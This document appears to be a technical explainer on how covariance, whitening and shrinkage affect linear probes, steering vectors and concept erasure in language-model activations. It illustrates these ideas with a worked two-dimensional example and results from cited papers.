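# Why covariance matters when probing, steering and erasing concepts in neural networks

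## Class means, covariance and whitening in a model's activations

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks. Many of its tools are used to find a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The simplest tools average the activations over texts that show the concept and over texts that do not, then use the difference between the two averages. Other tools also use the covariance, a matrix that describes how the activations vary around their averages and which of them vary together. Using the covariance affects how well a tool detects a concept, how completely it removes one, and how much else it disturbs when it changes a model's behaviour.

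A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most tools read the activation from the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

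To find a concept in that space, a researcher starts with labelled texts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran three instruction-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false and on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, and recorded the activation at the last token of each text. This gives two clouds of points for each concept, one per label.

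A linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. This projects the two clouds onto a line, and the probe works if they land in different places. Erasing moves the points so that no such score can separate the labels. Steering shifts activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a vector, to move points from one cloud towards the other and so change the model's output. Anomaly detection, a related task, needs only one cloud and flags activations that lie unusually far from it.

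### The mean difference

Write μ₁ = E[x | y = 1] for the average activation with the concept and μ₀ = E[x | y = 0] for the average without it. The mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀,

the arrow from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. It goes by several names: the mass-mean or difference-in-means direction in work on probes, and the CAA vector (for contrastive activation addition) in work on steering.

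A running example in two dimensions shows what this arrow leaves out. Two classes are equally common and have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0). Each activation consists of its class mean plus two kinds of variation that have nothing to do with the class:

x = ±(1, 0) + ε + 2z·(1, 1).

Here ε is noise with variance 1 in every direction, and z is a nuisance feature with mean 0 and variance 1. It represents some other property of the text, perhaps its formality, that moves both coordinates up or down together. Each class forms an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees and three times as long as it is wide. One ellipse sits two units to the right of the other, and they overlap heavily.

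### Variance and covariance

The variance of a single number is its average squared deviation from its mean, Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the number itself. The covariance of two numbers, Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])], is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For a whole activation with mean μ, the covariance matrix collects all of these:

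Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ].

The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu.

Researchers estimate Σ from a sample. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, an explainer on these tools, Feucht (2026) draws 800 points from a distribution with covariance [[0.9, −0.8], [−0.8, 3.5]] and estimates it as [[0.95, −0.88], [−0.88, 3.43]]. The estimate is close, but a close estimate is easy to get in two dimensions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the matrix has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and there are often only hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. Many tools therefore add a small constant (a ridge) to the diagonal of the estimated matrix before inverting it.

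Labels make it possible to compute two different covariances. The within-class covariance measures spread around each class's own mean and then averages over the classes:

Σ_W = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁,

where π is the share of examples with the concept and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances within each class. The total covariance, Σ_XX, measures spread around the overall mean and ignores the labels. The two differ by a simple term. An example's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its class mean plus the deviation of that class mean from the overall mean. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

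Σ_XX = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

In the running example the noise contributes [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and the nuisance feature contributes 4·[[1, 1], [1, 1]], so Σ_W = [[5, 4], [4, 5]] for both classes. The gap between the means adds ¼·(2, 0)(2, 0)ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and Σ_XX = [[6, 4], [4, 5]]. The extra unit in the top left corner is the concept itself, which the total covariance includes and the within-class covariance leaves out. (Some methods, conceptors among them, use the second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ] instead, without subtracting the mean. It equals Σ_XX here only because the two class means average to zero.)

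The ellipses are tilted because the variance within each class is 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and only 1 along the other diagonal, (1, −1). The standard deviations are therefore 3 and 1. The direction of greatest variance is called the first principal component, or PC1. Here PC1 is the (1, 1) diagonal, which accounts for 9 of the 10 units of within-class variance.

### Whitening, Mahalanobis distance and AUROC

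Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes a cloud round. A matrix W whitens x when

WΣWᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix, so that Wx has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Many matrices meet this condition, because a round cloud stays round under any rotation; as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer note in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015), there are infinitely many whitening procedures. A common choice is W = Σ^(−1/2), which Feucht describes as rescaling along the principal components and then rotating back to the original axes. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, uses this version.

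In the example, the within-class covariance gives W = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. This matrix shrinks vectors along (1, 1) to a third of their length and leaves vectors along (1, −1) unchanged, which turns the ellipses into circles. The class centres move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (2/3, −1/3) and (−2/3, 1/3), so the line between them is no longer horizontal.

The Mahalanobis distance of a point from the mean of a cloud is

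D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary distance after whitening, whichever W one picks, and it generalises counting how many standard deviations a number lies from its mean. Suppose two points are each exactly 3 units from the mean of one class, the first along (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). Their Mahalanobis distances under Σ_W are 1 and 3. If the class is Gaussian, about 61% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, but only about 1% have a larger one than the second, so the second point is much more unusual for the class.

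Euclidean lengths and angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows this for a layer read by a linear map. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix D, and the weights that read it by D⁻¹, leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the activations' lengths and the angles between them. In a small network trained on images of digits, such a change left every prediction intact, but the overlap between an activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after averaged only 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because the covariance Σ becomes DΣDᵀ and the D's cancel. Cain therefore treats whitening as one canonical choice of coordinates. Transformers allow fewer such changes than the argument assumes, because they normalise the residual stream before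 most layers read it, but the warning against taking Euclidean length at face value still applies.

One more measure is needed, for how well a score separates two classes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s₁ > s₀) + ½Pr(s₁ = s₀).

If two positive examples score 3 and 1 and two negative ones score 2 and 0, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling w or moving the threshold does not change it.

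### How unevenly activations spread

The example's figure of 90% of the variance in one direction is fairly typical. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten open-weight language models and found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along PC1. They trace this to massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger in magnitude than is typical, concentrated at a single token position and largely the same for every input.

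In some models that position is the first token of the text, and the imbalance almost disappears when Delisle and Tan exclude it. In other models the imbalance remains. The table gives the percentage of variance along PC1 in texts of up to 128 tokens. Special tokens are markers that carry no words, such as the one for the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without the first and special tokens |
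|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

A covariance matrix estimated from every token can thus differ greatly from one estimated from last tokens only, even in the same layer of the same model. Covariance also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% by layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the network, its share stays near 4–5% throughout, so the imbalance comes from training.

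Other measurements give a milder picture, partly because they measure different things. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured single coordinates rather than directions and found that the largest held about 9% of the variance on average and the top five about 19%. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components were enough to reach 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models needed hundreds at every depth. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It is 1 when one direction holds all the variance and d, the number of dimensions, when all directions share it equally. The within-class covariance of the running example has a ratio of 1.22. At the final layer, the ratio is 1.17 out of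 a possible 1,024 for GPT-2 medium, 113 out of 512 for Pythia-70m and 19 out of 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B's middle layer, it drops to 1.02.

The overall scale of the covariance differs between models even more than its shape does. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a step of length 1 that is very large for Llama is negligible for Gemma.

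A direction with high variance can carry little information about a concept. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the activations of eight models. Deleting PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Keeping only PC1 lowered accuracy from around 79–86% to 38–40%, little better than guessing. For finding concepts like these, PC1 is mostly nuisance variation, much like the (1, 1) direction in the example.

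### Length, rarity and effect

We can measure the size of a small step δ away from an activation in at least three ways. Its squared Euclidean length is δᵀδ. Its squared Mahalanobis length, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, measures how unusual the step is given the activations' covariance Σ. Its effect on the model's predictions is roughly proportional to δᵀGδ, where the matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. Σ depends on the data that pass through the layer and G on what the rest of the network does with them, and neither determines the other. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) states formally that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity.

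Quemy shifted activations at the final layer of GPT-2 small by 5% of a typical activation's length and measured how far the next-token distribution moved (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats). Steps along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive moved it by 6.0 nats on average, steps in random directions by 0.56, and steps along the eight directions of highest variance by only 0.12. Guda (2026) offers a geometric reason in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. Across eighteen models, the direction that the output layer uses for the predicted token is nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance.

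Pushing an activation along high-variance directions can also change a model's output substantially. At layer 6 of the same GPT-2 model, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations changed the predictions more than directions drawn uniformly. Much of the disagreement with the final-layer result probably comes from the difference in layer. At the final layer, only the output layer still uses the activation, whereas at layer 6 half of the network does. Quemy also found that the high-variance directions of layer 6 matter more to those remaining blocks than the directions that matter most to the output layer. The effect was extreme in a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining continuous vectors. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026)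 reports that a step along PC1 left only 1.5% of tokens unchanged, while steps of the same size in random directions left about 99.4% unchanged.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards various directions while holding their length constant, and found that sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Rotating towards mean differences for concepts such as gender and wealth disturbed later layers more than rotating towards random directions did. Whitening makes steps in different directions comparable in how rare they are but not in how much they affect the model, and a tool that changes a model has to account for both.

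### The mean difference alone, or with the covariance?

In the running example, the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so Δμ = (2, 0) gives it no weight. But the off-diagonal 4 in Σ_W means that the two coordinates vary together within each class. When the nuisance feature raises the first coordinate, it raises the second by the same amount, so the second coordinate, though useless on its own, indicates how much of the first is nuisance. Should a tool use Δμ alone, or Δμ together with Σ?

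The answer may depend on the task. A probe needs a line along which two tilted, overlapping ellipses separate. An eraser has to move the points, preferably not far, so that no weighted sum of their coordinates distinguishes the ellipses. Steering depends on where a push leaves the activation and how the rest of the network responds. Sadeghi and Becker built their experiments around the possibility that the answer differs between tasks, because a direction can predict a concept well through variation that merely correlates with it, without being the direction along which the model is easiest to change.

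## Choosing and estimating the covariance matrix

The simplest way to use covariance is to multiply the mean difference Δμ by the inverse of a covariance matrix Σ, which gives the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. This divides each principal component of Δμ by the variance along it, so directions in which activations vary widely count for less. Researchers compute Σ from sources such as labelled texts, unlabelled texts and the model's weights. They also use different estimators, and the choice matters most when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

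### Which activations to use

The within-class covariance Σ_W measures only the variation that the label does not explain. Pooling both classes into one matrix assumes that their clouds have about the same shape. If they do, and both are Gaussian, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ (Fisher's linear discriminant) is the direction that separates them best. In the running example,

Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1/9)·[[5, −4], [−4, 5]]·(2, 0) = (10/9, −8/9),

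which points along (5, −4). The negative weight uses the second coordinate to subtract the nuisance feature from the first. If the noise and the nuisance feature are Gaussian, a probe w has an AUROC of

Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣ_W w)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives 0.854 for (5, −4) and 0.736 for the mean difference.

The total covariance Σ_XX also contains the gap between the classes, so using it might seem to penalise the very direction one is looking for. With two classes, it gives the same direction as Σ_W. Since Σ_XX = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ,

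Σ_XX Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) = kΔμ,

where k = 1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ is a positive number. Multiplying both sides by Σ_XX⁻¹ gives Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = kΣ_XX⁻¹Δμ. In the example, Σ_XX⁻¹Δμ = (10/14, −8/14), which again points along (5, −4), and k = 14/9.

Labels are therefore needed only to estimate the two means. The covariance can be estimated from unlabelled texts of the same kind, and if the two classes have the same covariance, the share of those texts that show the concept affects only k. This fails with three or more classes, because Σ_XX then also includes differences from the other classes' means.

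The second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ] equals Σ_XX + μμᵀ, where μ is the overall mean, so it counts the mean's distance from the origin as variation. Moving both classes of the example up by 3 doesn't change how they differ, but the second-moment matrix becomes [[6, 4], [4, 14]], the adjusted direction becomes (7, −2), and the AUROC falls to 0.788. The effect can be large in a real model, because massive activations are nearly the same for every input and so contribute to the mean. There are still reasons to use this matrix in some methods. Feucht notes that it appears in the derivation of ROME, a method that edits facts stored in a model's weights and estimates the matrix from 100,000 sampled vectors.

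Neutral text, such as sentences from Wikipedia, is plentiful, but using its covariance assumes that nuisance features vary in it as they do in the texts of interest. An approximate match can be enough. If formality varied half as much in neutral text as in the example's two classes, the adjusted direction would be (2, −1), with an AUROC of 0.827. If it varied twice as much, the AUROC would be 0.848. But if formality moved the two coordinates in opposite directions in neutral text, the adjusted direction would be (5, 4), with an AUROC of 0.644, well below that of the mean difference.

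### The covariance of the unembedding vectors

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) compute the covariance from the model's weights instead of from texts. In its last step, a language model scores each token y in its vocabulary by x·γ(y), the dot product of the final activation x and a learned unembedding vector γ(y). The change of coordinates that Cain describes leaves these scores unchanged, so training on predictions does not determine the angles between unembedding vectors.

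To choose an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles), Park and colleagues add two assumptions. Concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English or French and male or female, should be orthogonal. And for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts should be uncorrelated. These assumptions still leave d numbers free, one for each dimension. Setting them all to 1 gives the causal inner product,

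⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b.

Σ_W⁻¹ turns a difference between activations into the weights of a probe. Cov(γ)⁻¹ does the reverse, starting from a difference between unembedding vectors such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). This difference is already a probe, because its dot product with the activation x is the difference between the two tokens' scores. Multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector to add to x.

Measuring activations in the same geometry therefore means multiplying them by Cov(γ)^(1/2), not by its inverse. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use this matrix to normalise differences between activations, and compare it with ordinary Euclidean length. The squared length of a step δ becomes δᵀCov(γ)δ, which is the variance across the vocabulary of the changes in token scores that δ would cause at the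 final layer. This length therefore measures the effect of a step rather than how rare the step is. Nguyen and Leng also apply it at earlier layers, where the remaining blocks transform the step before it reaches the output. Park and colleagues' theory does not cover those layers.

In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well in that model but failed in Gemma-2B. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the Euclidean inner product sometimes works because gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under it.

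But near-orthogonality is weak evidence for the causal inner product, because whitening produces it almost automatically. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a follow-up experiment by Park's group with words for emotions and with random categories of unrelated objects. Words for joy came out nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The random categories showed the same pattern, as did an untrained unembedding matrix. Random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B, so tests for near-orthogonality should be compared with that baseline. The same caveat applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats products near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable.

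Two later papers pursue the same aim with different matrices. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its inner product on activations, which depend on the input, instead of on fixed unembedding vectors. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two final activations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions they produce. For small steps, this amounts to using the covariance of γ with each token weighted by its current probability, so the matrix changes with the context.

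### Which results depend on the coordinates

Like the Mahalanobis distance, the ranking of examples along the covariance-adjusted direction does not depend on the choice of linear coordinates. If we replace x with x′ = Ax + t, where A is invertible, the direction becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. Its product with Ax equals the old score, and t adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking does not change.

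The mean difference does not have this property as a probe. Suppose the second coordinate of the running example is x₂ − x₁ instead of x₂. The class means are now (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the mean difference is (2, −2). This probe computes 2x₁ − 2(x₂ − x₁) = 4x₁ − 2x₂, and its AUROC rises from 0.736 to 0.827 although the data contain the same information. The covariance-adjusted probe has an AUROC of 0.854 in both cases.

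*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains this by distinguishing displacements, which transform by A, from probes, which transform by A⁻ᵀ. Δμ is a displacement, so adding it to an activation means the same thing in any coordinates. Using Δμ as probe weights, or adding a probe's weights to an activation, gives results that depend on the coordinates.

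Most remedies for a poor estimate give up some of this independence from the choice of coordinates. With a fixed ridge, the scores stay the same only when the data are rotated or shifted. If the ridge is set relative to the average variance, the scores also stay the same when all the data are rescaled by a common factor. The same is true of Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and of keeping only the leading principal components. With a diagonal covariance, the scores stay the same when individual coordinates are rescaled, but not when the data are rotated.

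How much this matters depends on where in the model one reads activations. An attention head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, so in ordinary attention one can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix, and all keys by its inverse transpose, without changing the model's output. Yao and colleagues point out that the function the model computes therefore does not determine the Euclidean angles between keys. This change does not affect the residual stream.

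### Fewer examples than dimensions

The standard estimate of Σ_W pools the deviations of n examples from their class means:

Σ̂_W = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂_yᵢ)(xᵢ − μ̂_yᵢ)ᵀ.

The deviations within each class sum to zero, so the rank of this matrix is at most n − 2. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is exactly zero along at least 3,098 directions, so the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse.

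The estimate is already poor before that point. If every true variance is 1 and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the variances along the estimated principal components range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix then gives the lowest-variance component about 34 times the weight of the highest, purely because of sampling noise. The pseudoinverse inverts only the nonzero variances, but it still gives the most weight to the smallest and least reliable of them. It also discards any part of Δμ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations.

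Adding a tiny constant λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the part of Δμ that the pseudoinverse discards then dominates the result, because it is multiplied by 1/λ. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ goes to 0, the direction of (Σ̂_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ approaches that of the component of Δμ perpendicular to all within-class deviations. In this limit, every training example of a class gets the same score, and the training AUROC is 1. Randomly shuffled labels would generally give a training AUROC of 1 too.

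With the pseudoinverse, Σ_W and Σ_XX can also give different directions. If Δμ lies partly outside the span of the within-class deviations, the pseudoinverse of Σ̂_W gives a direction inside that span, while the pseudoinverse of Σ̂_XX gives one perpendicular to it. The two methods agree when there is enough data, and adding the same positive λ to both matrices restores that agreement when there isn't.

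### Ridge and shrinkage

The usual remedy is a larger λ, which gives a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

As the ridge parameter λ grows, w_λ approaches the mean difference. Because λ has the units of a variance, Sadeghi and Becker express it in multiples of τ = tr(Σ_W)/d, the average within-class variance per dimension. A λ of 1 is about 100τ in their Llama model, which puts w_λ close to the mean difference, but less than a thousandth of τ in their Gemma model.

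Up to scale, adding λI is the same as replacing Σ_W by the weighted average (1 − α)Σ_W + ατI, with α = λ/(λ + τ). At λ = τ, the measured covariance and a perfectly round one count equally. In the example, τ = 5:

| λ | α | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, −0.80) | 0.854 |
| 0.1τ | 0.09 | (1, −0.73) | 0.852 |
| τ | 0.50 | (1, −0.40) | 0.810 |
| 10τ | 0.91 | (1, −0.07) | 0.749 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.736 |

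Here the ridge only does harm, because the covariance is known exactly. When it comes from a small sample, some ridge usually helps.

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage computes α from the data. As *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) sets out, it minimises the expected squared error of the estimated matrix, which gives

α = E‖S − Σ‖² / E‖S − τI‖²,

where S is the sample covariance and Σ the true one. The formula replaces both expectations with estimates. The noisier S is, the larger α becomes. The resulting direction is a member of the ridge family, with λ = ατ/(1 − α). But the criterion is the accuracy of the matrix, not of the probe, so the best λ for a probe may be different.

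Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used the Ledoit–Wolf covariance estimator to find directions that separate harmful prompts from safe ones. Without regularisation, their classifier lost up to 27 points of F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) when training data were scarce.

The Ledoit–Wolf formula can fail when applied to each class separately. With two examples in a class, the deviations from the class mean are equal and opposite, so their outer products are identical. The formula estimates noise from how much these products differ, so its noise estimate is zero and it does not shrink the covariance at all. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) avoids this by pooling the deviations of all classes before shrinking.

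Very large activations in a few coordinates cause a different problem. *Compression Hacking* (2025) points out that when one principal component dominates, it determines the average variance and so biases the Ledoit–Wolf estimate. In a layer where PC1 holds 99.7% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in Qwen-2.5-7B, τ is more than 300 times the average variance in the remaining directions. A ridge of τ then leaves Δμ almost unadjusted there, and even an α of 0.01 adds more than three times the average variance of those directions. One can leave out the token positions that carry massive activations, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinking, or extend the search to much smaller values of λ.

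### Simpler matrices and more data

A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero. It needs only d numbers and handles a few oversized coordinates well. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026), which has 200 clean examples, uses a diagonal matrix across the thousands of activation coordinates and Ledoit–Wolf only across the 28 to 48 scores that summarise the layers. But a diagonal matrix cannot correct for correlated nuisance features. In the running example, both variances are 5, so it gives the same direction as the mean difference.

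Another option is to keep only the leading principal components and invert the covariance among them. This removes the low-variance directions, where the estimate is worst, but the concept may lie in those directions. In the example, PC1 alone gives an AUROC of 0.631, while the low-variance direction (1, −1) alone gives 0.841.

More data is the most direct remedy, and the covariance can be estimated from unlabelled texts. But the number of tokens overstates the amount of data, because tokens from one text share its topic and style. If a quantity has a correlation of ρ between any two tokens of the same text, m tokens from one text estimate the quantity's average about as well as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens. With ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 tokens in 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each are equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones. Ledoit–Wolf treats the tokens as independent, so it tends to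 shrink too little.

### Choosing λ and checking the estimate

A sensible way to choose λ for a probe is to try a range of values and compare the AUROC on held-out texts. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the last. In their main experiments, held-out AUROC was highest when λ was near τ, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. But when they cut each review to its first 24 words and added a short closing phrase, the best λ for sentiment in Llama rose from 3τ to 32τ.

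All tokens from one text should go into the same split, as should different answers to the same question. Otherwise the held-out examples resemble the training examples too closely, and the comparison favours a λ that is too small. The final AUROC should be measured on a third set that was not used to choose λ. Held-out AUROC measures only how well a probe detects a concept, so a λ chosen this way may not work well for steering.

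The most familiar sign of a bad covariance estimate is much better performance on training data than on held-out data. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) describes this gap for discriminant analysis on word embeddings. Other signs are that all training examples of a class get nearly identical scores, or that a probe trained on shuffled labels still separates the training examples by those labels.

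Unstable directions are another warning sign. Mohammad and Bayazıt's directions were stable across five random splits of the data, with cosine similarities above 0.97. Stability alone does not show that the covariance is right, because a very large λ also gives stable directions if the mean difference is stable.

For Mahalanobis distances, the check has to use new data. On the examples used to compute an invertible covariance matrix, the average squared distance is almost exactly the number of dimensions, d, however bad the estimate is. On new examples from the same distribution, the average should also be close to d, but it is about 2d if the data are Gaussian and the covariance was estimated from only twice as many examples as dimensions. Min and colleagues therefore leave out each calibration example in turn and refit the covariance of the layer scores before scoring that example. A threshold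 based on distances computed without leaving examples out would be too low and would flag too many normal inputs.

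## Building a probe: mean difference or covariance-adjusted direction

A linear probe needs a weight vector w and a threshold. Researchers commonly choose w in one of three ways, all of which start from the same labelled activations.

The mean-difference probe uses w = Δμ and scores a new activation x by Δμ·x. The usual threshold is the score of m = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, the midpoint between the class means.

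The covariance-adjusted probe uses the w that solves (Σ_W + λI)w = Δμ. The midpoint can again serve as the threshold.

Logistic regression has no closed formula. It models the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))) and searches numerically for the w and b that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))),

with the labels y coded as +1 and −1. Most implementations add a penalty (c/2)‖w‖², where a larger c keeps the weights smaller.

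### The best linear score

Suppose that both classes are Gaussian and share the covariance Σ_W. The evidence that x provides for one class over the other is the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Each log density contains the term −½xᵀΣ_W⁻¹x, which cancels in the ratio and leaves

log [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹(x − m).

This is a linear score with weights w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Under these assumptions, it ranks examples by their density ratio, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the highest AUROC of any score, linear or not. If the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and a probe with a curved boundary can do better.

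The same direction is also the best linear one in a weaker sense that does not require Gaussian data. Define the separation of a probe as the gap between the classes' mean scores, in standard deviations:

d(w) = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣ_W w).

Substituting u = Σ_W^(1/2)w turns this into u·(Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)/‖u‖, which is largest when u points along the whitened mean difference Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back to w gives w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The covariance-adjusted probe is therefore the mean-difference probe applied after whitening, and its separation is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means.

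In the running example, the mean difference gives a separation of 2/√5 = 0.894 standard deviations and the direction (5, −4) gives 10/√45 = 1.491. With the threshold at the midpoint, accuracy rises from 67% to 77%. Writing out the scores shows where the gain comes from:

x₁ = ±1 + ε₁ + 2z

5x₁ − 4x₂ = ±5 + 5ε₁ − 4ε₂ + 2z.

The nuisance feature z has twice the weight of the class signal in x₁ alone, but only two fifths of the signal's weight in the adjusted score. The best probe keeps a little of z because removing it completely, with the direction (1, −1), would increase the noise ε relative to the signal and give a separation of only 1.414.

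### What logistic regression finds

Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of x, which is the form logistic regression fits. With unlimited data and no regularization penalty, logistic regression therefore also finds Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth*.

It behaves differently with few examples. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear boundary can almost always separate the classes perfectly. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that the loss then has no minimum. Doubling a separating w makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Sadeghi and Becker note that penalised probes approach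 the same solution as the penalty approaches zero.

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, not on the covariance of all the examples, but it can still subtract a nuisance feature. Without the noise ε, the two classes in the running example would lie on parallel lines along (1, 1). With enough examples, the widest margin would then be perpendicular to those lines, with weights along (1, −1).

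A very strong penalty has the opposite effect. It keeps w close to zero, where every example gets nearly the same predicted probability π, and setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

w ≈ π(1 − π)Δμ/c.

Depending on its penalty, a logistic regression probe can be close to the mean difference Δμ, the covariance-adjusted direction Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, or a maximum-margin direction. A comparison between trained probes and the mean difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the penalty was set.

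### Filters and patterns

The weights (5, −4) are easy to misread because the second coordinate gets a large weight although its average is the same in both classes. Neuroscientists made this mistake when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign that a brain region was involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns, which people confuse when they read weights this way. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

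In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which gives both channels weights of equal size, but the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to operate could cut the wrong tissue.

Every linear probe has a pattern, and one can compute it from the covariance. Let s = w·x be the probe's score, and split each activation's deviation from the overall mean into a part proportional to the score and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

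x − μ = a(s − E[s]) + e.

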